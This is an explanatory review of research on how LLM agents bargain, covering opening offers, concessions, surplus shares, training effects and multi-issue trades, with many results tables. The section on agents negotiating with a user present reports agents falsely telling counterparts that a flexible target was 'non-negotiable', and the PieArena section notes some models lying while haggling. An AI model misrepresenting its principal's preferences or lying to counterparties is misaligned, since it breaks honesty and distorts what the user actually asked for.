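| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller | Opening as seller | Concession rate as buyer | Concession rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
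| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% | 2.06 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 2.07 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% | 1.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% | 2.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened highest and conceded fastest, yet it got the largest share and closed the most deals. This looks less odd once we convert the rates into prices. With a limit of 60, an o3 seller would open at about 182. After giving up 55% of the distance to its limit, it would ask for 115, and after doing so again, 85. A GPT-4.1 seller would go from 124 to 91 to 75. At each step o3 makes the larger cut and is still asking for more. (Real negotiations don't follow the averages this neatly.)

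A high opening also leaves room for several large cuts, so the seller can find the price at which the buyer stops refusing and still reach a deal before the tenth round. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as price discrimination, meaning that the seller charges each buyer close to the most that buyer will pay. They note that o3 sellers took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% from another copy of o3. Those figures show that some models resisted better than others, but not that o3 was discovering each buyer's limit. Testing that would require varying the buyer's limit while keeping the item and opponent the same, and checking whether the price changed with it.

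As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, got the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Its first counteroffer was 37% below the seller's asking price, close to o3's 39%, but it raised its later offers faster. A buyer with a limit of 100 who first offered 50 would next offer about 84 and then 95 at Flash's rate of concession, or about 74 and then 86 at o3's.

Conceding quickly could make a buyer lose deals as well as overpay. A buyer who has jumped from 50 to 95 has almost nothing left to offer, and a seller who has seen the price rise that quickly has reason to wait for more. If the seller waits too long, the buyer leaves. Flash's negotiations as a buyer were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average, which fits this account but doesn't establish it. Bergemann and colleagues calculated concession rates only from valid deals, so the rates don't directly measure concessions in the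 negotiations that failed.

As a seller, Flash conceded almost as fast as o3 and closed almost as many deals, but it got 57.6% of the surplus against o3's 77.0%. The obvious difference is that Flash opened at about twice its limit and o3 at three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did well as a seller, with an ordinary opening and the slowest concessions, but it had the lowest deal rate of the five sellers. So fast concessions went with poor results for buyers but not for sellers, whose results also depended on their opening prices.

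All of this evidence is correlational. The five models differ in many ways besides their openings and concessions, and nobody made o3 open lower to test the effect. All five also had the same haggling advice in their prompts, and o3 may simply have followed it better. Some supporting evidence comes from a 2022 study by Green and Plunkett, cited by Bergemann and colleagues. Green and Plunkett used records of eBay sales to train neural networks to bargain, and the resulting buyers did better than people by opening more aggressively and haggling for longer.

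High demands didn't lead to deadlock when strong negotiators met. Two copies of o3 reached agreement in 99.3% of the cases where a worthwhile deal existed. The seller's limit fell in a narrow, fairly predictable band, which left less private information than in Chatterjee and Samuelson's example, so the 99.3% isn't comparable with their 56%.

In the remaining 200 listings, where no price suited both sides, most buyers rarely got a deal. But when o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of these negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5%. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.5%, and o3 itself never did. A strong optimizer would never have accepted these prices, since walking away carried no penalty and the prompt told the sellers to check every offer against their limit. The o3 buyer got far more of these deals than any other buyer, which suggests that its pressure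 on weaker sellers contributed.

### Training a model to hold out, then to close

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. This evidence is closer to causal because it compares each model before and after training on the same listings.

The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1 through reinforcement learning. They made eight attempts at each negotiation, and the training strengthened the behaviour in attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

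The table gives each model's surplus share and deal rate against GPT-4.1. The product of the two, in bold, is roughly the model's average share when failed deals count as zero.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller | 39% × 97% = **38%** | 58% × 49% = **29%** | 40% × 99% = **40%** |
| 14B buyer | 23% × 97% = **23%** | 45% × 72% = **32%** | 22% × 96% = **21%** |
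| 8B seller | 33% × 80% = **26%** | 61% × 70% = **43%** | 32% × 78% = **25%** |
| 8B buyer | 22% × 70% = **16%** | 41% × 86% = **35%** | 20% × 70% = **14%** |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. Their share of the surplus in completed deals rose in all four cases, but they usually closed fewer deals. The 14B seller got 58% of the surplus in the deals it made but failed to close half of the possible ones, so it earned less overall than before training. In the other three cases, the models earned more overall. The models also increased their share against o3-mini, which they had not faced in training.

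Reinforcement learning reversed most of this. The models again closed about as many deals as before training, on about the same terms. The 8B seller also went back to selling below its limit. When no worthwhile deal existed, it did this in 4% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation, and 4% after reinforcement learning.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the scoring. A model scored its share of the surplus when it closed a profitable deal, and zero when it either walked away or accepted a loss, so training favoured closing. This explains the return of loss-making sales reasonably well, but it is less convincing for the lost surplus, because a model that maximised its average share would have kept the 43% that the 8B seller earned after imitation instead of going back to 25%. The score also gave credit for well-formed tool calls and consistent offers, and the runs were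 short and used a single opponent, so the training may have been poor at finding the better strategy.

The experiment shows that training can change how readily a model concedes without changing its general capability. But it was a pilot study with two small models, and it doesn't establish which type of training dominates in commercial models.

### Comparing models with an ideal bargainer

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the 2026 study of supply contracts, measures how far the models fell short of the best possible play, something the results above don't show. It compares their play with a Bayesian benchmark, in which both sides play optimally and update their beliefs correctly after each offer. Its experiments cover 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

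A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether expected demand is 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. A buyer with high demand would like the seller to think demand is low, because the seller would then ask for less.

In the benchmark, the parties agree within two rounds. If the buyer opens, they agree in the first round. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in the second round. As in the bicycle example, the seller learns from the refusal which type of buyer it is facing.

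The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the main negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available surplus before any deduction for delay. Of the missing 4.6 percentage points, 2.9 came from deals on poor terms, 1.1 from failed deals and 0.6 from loss-making contracts. They lost far more by negotiating slowly. After the deduction for delay, they captured only 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% for the benchmark.

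Penalizing delay changes which models do well. Bergemann and colleagues' tournament did not penalize delay within its ten rounds, but here a party could lose between 10% and 60% of its payoff with every round. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the buyer that conceded too quickly in that tournament, reached agreement with a copy of itself in 2.45 rounds, faster than any other model here. After the deduction for delay, the two copies together kept 79% of the surplus, also the best result. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max found better contracts than most models but took 3.75 rounds and kept 51%.

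The models seem to have solved part of the problem. Buyers who made the first offer proposed about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low, revealing their demand truthfully, as the benchmark predicts. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two levels. An ideal seller would instead make an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A middle offer suits neither type of buyer well, and the buyer's response reveals less about their demand, so the parties need more rounds to find the right contract.

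The researchers also classified the reasoning behind each move. High-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones in about 14% of their moves on average, compared with 1% for buyers whose demand really was low. In theory, the rate for high-demand buyers should change with their patience, and it did, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

The researchers changed some conditions while keeping the models the same, so they could identify several causes. Removing the cost of delay from the instructions lengthened negotiations from 3.4 rounds to 4.0, so that cost did make the models hurry somewhat. Limiting the models to exchanging numbers, without written messages, lowered the agreement rate from 98.9% to 96.4% and the surplus captured before the deduction for delay from 95.4% to 92.8%. When GPT-5.2 used more reasoning, it agreed sooner and lost less to delay, but the split of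 the surplus hardly changed.

How a model bargains correlates with which company made it, but the study doesn't establish why. When models played copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With two copies of Qwen3-Max, the buyer got 91%. The copies were equally capable, so the seller can't have done badly because it faced a stronger opponent. The pattern persisted when the models could exchange only numbers, so persuasive language doesn't explain it. It could come from training data, how each company rewards its models, or something else the study didn't vary.

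Loss-making contracts came mostly from the weakest models. At least one side accepted an expected loss in 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20% of Qwen2.5-14B's. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and zero for the three strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only models in the study that don't reason step by step before answering, but they were also the oldest, so we can't be sure which of these explains their higher rates. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Buyers had the harder calculation because their revenue depended on uncertain demand, while sellers only had to check that the payment covered their costs.

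## Whether models concede for a reason or from habit

A concession is strategic if it depends on the facts that determine whether conceding is worthwhile, such as the deadline and each side's patience, alternatives and beliefs about the other, and habitual if it stays the same when those facts change. For example, a bicycle seller who drops the price from 95 to 80 may have worked out that this buyer would refuse 95, or may take 15 off whenever anyone says no.

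Habits can still be profitable. A seller who always opens high and makes large early cuts will do well against many buyers, but will make the same cuts for a buyer who was about to pay more.

### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers can distinguish strategic concessions from habitual ones by running the same negotiation twice with one factor changed and comparing the offers. Suppose the bicycle seller has no other buyer in the first run and drops to 80. In the second run, the only difference is that a neighbour has offered 85. A strategic seller would not go below 85, while a habitual one would drop to 80 again.

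To test whether an agent concedes for a reason, researchers have to change a factor that should affect its offers. In Rubinstein's model, for example, a poor outside option makes no difference, so an agent would be correct to make the same offers with or without one. The offers should also change in the right direction. A seller who concedes more after finding a second buyer is reacting, but not sensibly. Researchers can also change something irrelevant, such as the order in which the instructions list the options, and check that the offers stay the same.

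In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varying the models' patience changed both the split and the pace of the talks. The talks took 3.39 rounds on average when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, but 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4 and 2.82 when the seller's was 0.4. Models acting purely from habit would have reached the same split at the same speed every time. But the split changed less than it should have, so the models may have started from a habitual division and adjusted it slightly.

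*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, on two versions of the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. In the standard version, a rejection leaves both players with nothing, so the responder gains by accepting any offer above zero. In the other version, a responder who rejects gets 40 points, and so should refuse any lower offer. The models received the same offers in both versions.

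Only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, set its threshold correctly. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B accepted everything under both rules, so it took 10 points when it could have had 40. These results don't show that reasoning training caused R1-Distill's success, since no other model had it and Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode.

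Some of the same models also changed their behavior in response to an irrelevant change. In a repeated game where two players choose whether to cooperate, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

### A house sale with six balances of power

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. The human negotiations came from an earlier dataset. Each model (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini) played 100 negotiations against a copy of itself.

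To measure the timing of concessions, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *d* is the middle of the curve, *b* is half the total movement, *a* is how abruptly the offers move, and *c* sets when they move fastest. The researchers' "burstiness" measure multiplies *a* by *b*, after rescaling both, to capture the peak speed of concession. Their rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*| × *T*), where *T* is the number of turns and 1.32/|*a*| is the length of the fast stretch. With *a* = 1 and five turns, the index is 0.74. The index is near 1 when the movement came in one short burst and near 0 when it was spread throughout the talks.

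People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint, and conceded in bursts. Their rigidity was 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. GPT-4.1-mini's rigidity as a buyer was 0.008, which Shah and colleagues interpret as over-compliance. That reading is doubtful because the buyer's curve centred on $225,000, which was also the median deal, so this buyer gave up almost nothing. The rigidity index measures when offers move, not how far, and five or six turns are few for fitting a four-parameter curve.

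The researchers then changed the balance of power by rewriting the prompts. A strong seller was in no hurry and had a house in high demand, while a weak one needed to sell in a recession. A strong buyer had similar houses to choose from, while a weak one had a growing family and no other leads. The price limits stayed the same. The table gives median prices, in thousands of dollars, for the runs that included a description of the house and recent sales nearby.

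| Scenario | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

Sellers should get a higher price when they are strong, and buyers should pay more when they are weak. GPT-4o-mini's price never changed. With o4-mini, the weak seller got $8,700 more than the strong one. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers did pay more when they were weak, but its sellers got the same price whether they were strong or weak. Without the background information, GPT-4.1-mini's price was $225,000 in all six scenarios.

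The timing of concessions was no more sensible. With the background information, GPT-4.1-nano was more rigid in a strong position (0.71) than in a weak one (0.54), as one might expect. Without that information, it was less rigid in a strong position (0.24) than in a weak one (0.74).

Much of this looks like habit, but the prompts may explain some of it. In the buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print, the target price is $225,000, even for the weak buyer. A buyer that opens there and refuses to move may be following instructions. The human data also cover only the plain sale, so the study can't show whether people would have adapted better to the six scenarios.

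Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to support that conclusion. Tests with a wider range of models do find that more capable models negotiate better.

### Counterparts with known limits

In TERMS-Bench, a language model negotiates with a programmed counterpart instead of a second language model. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way in May 2026. It also tested three simple programs that concede by a fixed rule, giving up 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their limit with every offer.

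The table shows some of the results for negotiations in which a worthwhile deal existed. The surplus share counts failed deals as zero.

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% |
| 30% program | 99.9% | 38.7% |
| 1% program | 92.2% | 27.3% |
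| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% |

The newer models closed deals at nearly the same rate, but their shares of the surplus differed by up to 17 percentage points. Among them, Doubao closed the most deals and got the smallest share. All twelve newer models beat the best of the three habitual programs, while GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, lost to all three. Beating these programs doesn't prove that a model concedes strategically, because a program with a better opening price might have done as well.

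Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of counterparts, one whose messages gave away its stance and one whose messages revealed little. A program set the counterparts' prices, and the messages never affected them. An ideal negotiator can't lose from extra information, because it could ignore it. Yet all 13 models got a smaller share from the more revealing counterparts. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and it was statistically clear for nine models individually.

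Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the models conceding too much in response to warm messages and handling pressure badly. The loss shrank for all eleven models in a second version of the test, which used real Amazon products with known price ranges. A model that has a reference price may rely less on the other side's tone.

The models also had to report their estimates of the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. The error in these estimates should shrink as offers come in, but for every leading model it stayed flat or grew over the ten rounds.

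To find out whether bad estimates were the problem, the researchers gave the models the correct probabilities, calculated from the offers so far. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible strategy. Telling it the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance more than closed the gap, so its difficulty was in deciding what to do while uncertain. GPT-4o-mini gained little even with all the facts. But in some further runs that exposed hidden information, leading models closed only a limited part of the gap.

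Zhang and colleagues also sorted the models into five bargaining styles, including "anchor-and-hold", "anchor-and-concede" and "accepter". The models faced six kinds of counterpart, some of which reacted strongly to the agent's recent moves while others mostly followed their own hidden limits. Each model kept the same style against all six. A model can still adjust its offers within a style, but its general approach seems to depend more on the model than on the situation.

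### Model-specific styles and the pull of the first offer

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found similar differences when they reran NegotiationArena, a 2024 set of bargaining games, with six newer models. In the main buying and selling game, the seller's limit was 40 and the buyer's was 60. Each model played 120 games in each role. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in both, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both.

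Ríos and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that better reasoning leads models to one rational strategy. It is weaker evidence that the models act from habit, because when negotiators don't know each other's limits, theory often allows several stable ways to play, and two strategic models could settle into different ones.

Another experiment varied the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits from 10 to 90. Sellers did better when the gap was small, and buyers did better when it was large. The advantage switched at a gap of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible reason is that sellers add a customary markup to their own cost, which would leave most of any extra surplus to the buyer.

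The sellers' opening prices support this to some extent. In 100 games with varying limits, the openings clustered at round numbers, especially 50, instead of rising smoothly with the seller's cost. The opening price also predicted the final price. The rank correlation between the two was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that a higher opening price always went with a higher final price.

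Ríos and colleagues call this anchoring, but the correlation overstates how much the opening price influences the sale price. They expressed both prices as a fraction of the distance between the two limits. If a seller always opened at 50 and always sold at 45, these fractions would rise and fall together whenever the limits changed, even if the opening had no influence on the sale. The models also chose their own opening prices, whereas a clean test would assign them at random.

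*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) also found that opening offers largely determined the final terms, here in negotiations over several issues. Agents that received the other side's preferences described them accurately in their reasoning but didn't reliably get better deals. They often gave the other side what it valued without asking for enough in return. When the researchers made the agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

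### What users and emotions change

Two experiments in 2026 changed the social setting of a negotiation but not the negotiators' payoffs. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents that had only a written description of their user's preferences with agents that could talk to the user during the negotiation. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user and had to approve the final deal. The study covered seven games and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 Flash.

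Agents with a user made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. They also opened more aggressively on average and earned 13.7% more, though Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be due to chance.

The smaller concessions partly reflect longer talks. Pan and colleagues measured concession size by dividing the total movement by the number of offers after the first. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for agents without one, so the same total movement would give an average concession less than half as large. The higher earnings are better evidence that these agents bargained harder.

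The agents seem to have responded mainly to what the user told them, though the user's power to veto a deal might also have given them a good reason to hold out. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". When the user gave real guidance only at the beginning, the gain was 7.0%.

Agents sometimes presented flexible preferences as fixed. In one negotiation, the user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the price was "non-negotiable". Agents did this in 17.35% of negotiations with a user and 2.92% without one, and it had almost no relationship with how much they earned.

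*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, August 2026) used prompts to give buyers and sellers emotions. It tested five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In half the conditions, the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so the deal rate should never have exceeded 50%.

| Buyer's emotion | Deal rate | Seller's average price cut per round, as a share of the retail price |
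|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 12.7% |
| None assigned | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 4.5% |

Sellers cut their prices fastest for angry buyers, who then almost never bought. A seller has some reason to offer a bigger discount to an angry buyer, who may be about to leave, but the seller's own anger is a weaker reason to concede. Angry sellers were told to "respond firmly" and resist discounts, yet they cut their prices by 11.8% per round, compared with 3.7% for happy sellers. Both had the same costs, so this is strong evidence that wording can change how much sellers concede without changing their reasons to concede.

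### Agreeableness and the other explanations

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* suggests that this training could lead a model to concede too early or accept the other side's framing, whether or not that helps. It presents this only as a possible explanation.

Some results fit this explanation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could earn as much as people, but they did so through concessions and proposals meant to win acceptance, while people tended to insist on fairness. In TERMS-Bench, models, including some from 2026, also lost to counterparts whose messages were revealing.

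Agreeableness doesn't explain other results. GPT-4o-mini missed almost half of the worthwhile deals in TERMS-Bench, although an agreeable model should at least close deals. In the house sale, two copies of the same model often settled at one side's limit, when two equally agreeable negotiators should have met near the middle. The target price in the buyer's prompt better explains the deals at $225,000.

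Prompt wording is the explanation with the best causal evidence, because Luca and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the costs and budgets fixed. Pan and colleagues' experiment also supports it. Wording and agreeableness may interact, since a model trained to please people could be especially sensitive to tone.

Weak planning explains some failures, mostly those of older models. Even when GPT-4o-mini had facts about its counterpart, it couldn't use them well, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 could. Similarly, the agents with better information in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) failed to use it to bargain hard.

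Models may also imitate human haggling. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2020 study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which sellers' offers gradually fell and buyers' gradually rose. A model that had learned from similar exchanges could reproduce this pattern without calculation. The clearest sign of imitation comes from Qwen3-32B in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game. When rejecting an offer began to earn it 40 points, the model started to reject offers of up to 30, close to the point at which people typically refuse. It still accepted offers of 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned it 7 and 3 more points. However, the models in the house sale didn't copy people's tendency to settle at the midpoint.

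The effect of imitation depends on the examples. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models trained on example negotiations conceded too much in 29.4% of cases in one game, more often than before training. But Bergemann and colleagues' small models learned to hold out when they imitated DeepSeek-R1.

Reinforcement learning can make models yield less. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* reports that it made concessions more selective, so that models kept what was worth most to them and gave up what was worth less. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model trained on its economic results captured more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. These results show that training can change how readily a model yields, but they don't explain why the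 original models yielded. Testing the agreeableness explanation directly would require running the same negotiations with one model before and after its training on human ratings, which none of these studies did.

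## Compromise across several issues

In the bicycle sale, the two sides negotiated only the price, so any gain for one was a loss for the other. Most contracts also cover terms such as delivery, guarantees and payment, and the two sides rarely care about all of them equally.

Suppose A and B have to settle a price and a delivery date. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much they matter to it. A puts 70 on the price and 30 on the date, and B does the reverse. A side that gets everything it wants on an issue earns all its points for that issue, and if the two meet halfway, each earns half of its points.

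| Agreement | A's points | B's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meet halfway on both issues | 35 + 15 = 50 | 15 + 35 = 50 | 100 |
| A gets its price, B gets its date | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| A gives up the date, they meet halfway on the price | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| A gets its price and two-sevenths of what it wants on the date | 79 | 50 | 129 |

Meeting halfway on every issue leaves each side 20 points worse off than trading the date for the price. The trade is a Pareto improvement on the halfway deal, meaning that it makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. Negotiation researchers call this kind of exchange logrolling. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1970 paper by Froman and Cohen for the term. Logrolling works here because A and B weight the issues differently. If both put 70 on the price, their combined points would add up to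 100 in every possible deal, so one side could gain only if the other lost.

A does better from the trade even though it accepts B's full demand on the date. A loses 15 points on the date compared with meeting halfway, but gains 35 from the better price. The argument that a strong optimizer never concedes relies on the assumption that a concession lowers the payoff of whoever makes it. Here the concession lowers A's payoff on the date, but the package as a whole raises A's total.

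If A gives up the date and asks for nothing in return, it ends up with 35 points. The total still rises from 100 to 120, because B values the date more than A does, but B gains more than those 20 points and A loses some. So a high total doesn't show that two negotiators traded well, because one of them may have given in on an issue the other valued more.

### Creating surplus and claiming it

Negotiators create surplus by raising the total and claim it by raising their own part. These aims can conflict. For example, A could pretend to care a great deal about the date and give way on it only reluctantly. If B would accept any deal worth at least the 50 points of the halfway deal, A could get its full price and still keep two-sevenths of what it wants on the date. A would then have 79 points, but the total would be 129 instead of 140 because A kept part of an issue that matters more to B.

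If B exaggerates too, neither side can tell which trades are good. As with private reservation prices, sharing information honestly makes a better deal possible but weakens the bargaining position of the side that shares it.

Different priorities are not the only source of joint gains. In one of the business-school cases in *PieArena*, the test by Zhu and colleagues, a recruiter and a candidate may both prefer more office work, and only have to discover that they agree. In another, an inventor licenses a compound to a company, and the inventor is more confident than the company that regulators will approve it. Suppose the inventor puts the chance at 80% and the company at 20%. A bonus of $10 million on approval is then worth $8 million to the inventor and costs the company $2 million in expectation, so both prefer it to a fixed payment of $5 million. (At least one of them is wrong about the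 odds.)

### How much surplus the models find

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* cites a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues in which language models were weaker at the cooperative reasoning needed to compromise across several issues. *PieArena*, from February 2026, reports more mixed results.

Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept 13. To be included, a model generally had to walk away when no worthwhile deal existed and complete a valid multi-issue deal with a copy of itself. The researchers also collected 167 sessions with MBA students. In 23 of these, two students negotiated with each other, and in the rest a student faced GPT-5.

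The student pairs and the models playing against themselves negotiated the same case, in which a firm hires a temporary consultant. The two sides must agree on the start date, division, city, salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. The candidate has debts and prefers a signing bonus to the same amount in salary, up to a limit, while the firm especially values one division and one city. The score is the joint surplus divided by the largest possible joint surplus. The students averaged 0.874.

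Each model played itself 20 times, first without planning aids and then with them. The aids made the model track what the other side seemed to want and plan its goals and tactics for each round.

| Model | Without aids | Compared with students | With aids | Confirmed deals out of 20, without and with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | higher | 0.970 | 19, 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | higher | 0.948 | 20, 18 |
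| Grok 4 | 0.943 | higher | 0.941 | 18, 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | no clear difference | 0.941 | 19, 18 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.902 | no clear difference | 0.938 | 16, 15 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | no clear difference | 0.962 | 19, 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.842 | no clear difference | 0.934 | 18, 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.822 | lower | 0.860 | 19, 17 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 0.814 | lower | 0.891 | 16, 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | lower | 0.895 | 18, 16 |
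| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | lower | 0.903 | 19, 20 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 0.780 | lower | 0.860 | 19, 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | lower | 0.860 | 20, 12 |

Without aids, three models found clearly more surplus than the students and six found clearly less. With aids, five models found clearly more and none found clearly less. The aids made a statistically clear difference for six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 3, and almost no difference for the three that were already ahead of the students. So some of the weaker models could find better trades but didn't look for them unless they had the aids.

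The scores leave out negotiations without a confirmed deal, which in some cases makes the aids look more helpful than they were. If those negotiations count as zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score falls from 0.75 to 0.52 with the aids and Grok 3's falls from 0.81 to 0.72, while Claude Opus 4.5's still rises from 0.76 to 0.90. Scoring them as zero may be too harsh, since a deal also went unconfirmed when the two sides wrote down different terms.

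In a later experiment, a model missed joint gains that it had enough information to find. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each instructed to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them chose a single plan to put to a vote, and unless all three voted yes, every group got only a fallback payoff. Two of the four plans would have benefited everyone. The proposer chose one of those two in only 6 of 60 games, whereas a random choice would have done so half the time.

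When Ali also displayed how many groups gained under each plan, the proposer chose a mutually beneficial one in 31 of 60 games. This was an improvement, but only about as good as choosing at random. The model could have worked out the counts itself, because it saw the payoffs in both versions. Across both versions, voters approved all 37 plans that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose voted against each of the other 83. A strong optimizer acting as proposer would have expected those vetoes.

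### Good at creating, good at claiming

Models that find a large joint surplus with a copy of themselves don't necessarily get a large share against others. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the students in the consulting case. But when the 13 models played each other in two other multi-issue cases, it ranked first by how much more of the surplus it took than its opponent, though its lead over the next few was too small to be certain. It ranked 11th in haggling over a single price, where several models also lied more often. GPT-5 did well on all three measures, ranking first on price, third in the multi-issue cases and first in joint surplus.

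GPT-5 also negotiated directly with the students. In one exercise, students sold a small property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus across 68 sessions. The students were always the sellers, so the difference in roles may account for some of the gap.

In the other case, a marketing job with seven issues, the students took 53.8% in 40 sessions, a lead small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 had its planning aids throughout, while the students had just received coaching on this type of negotiation. The results don't show whether the coaching or the extra issues removed GPT-5's advantage. Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 "matches or outperforms" trained students, but only the haggling over price supports "outperforms".

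### Concessions that get nothing back

A negotiator should find trades more easily if it knows what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, from May 2026, tested this with a car sale covering ten terms, including price, delivery, model, interior and warranty. Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, played both sides, with new random priorities in each negotiation. The researchers gave neither agent, one agent or both a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. A score of 0 marks the point at which an agent would walk away, and 1 marks its ideal contract.

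| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

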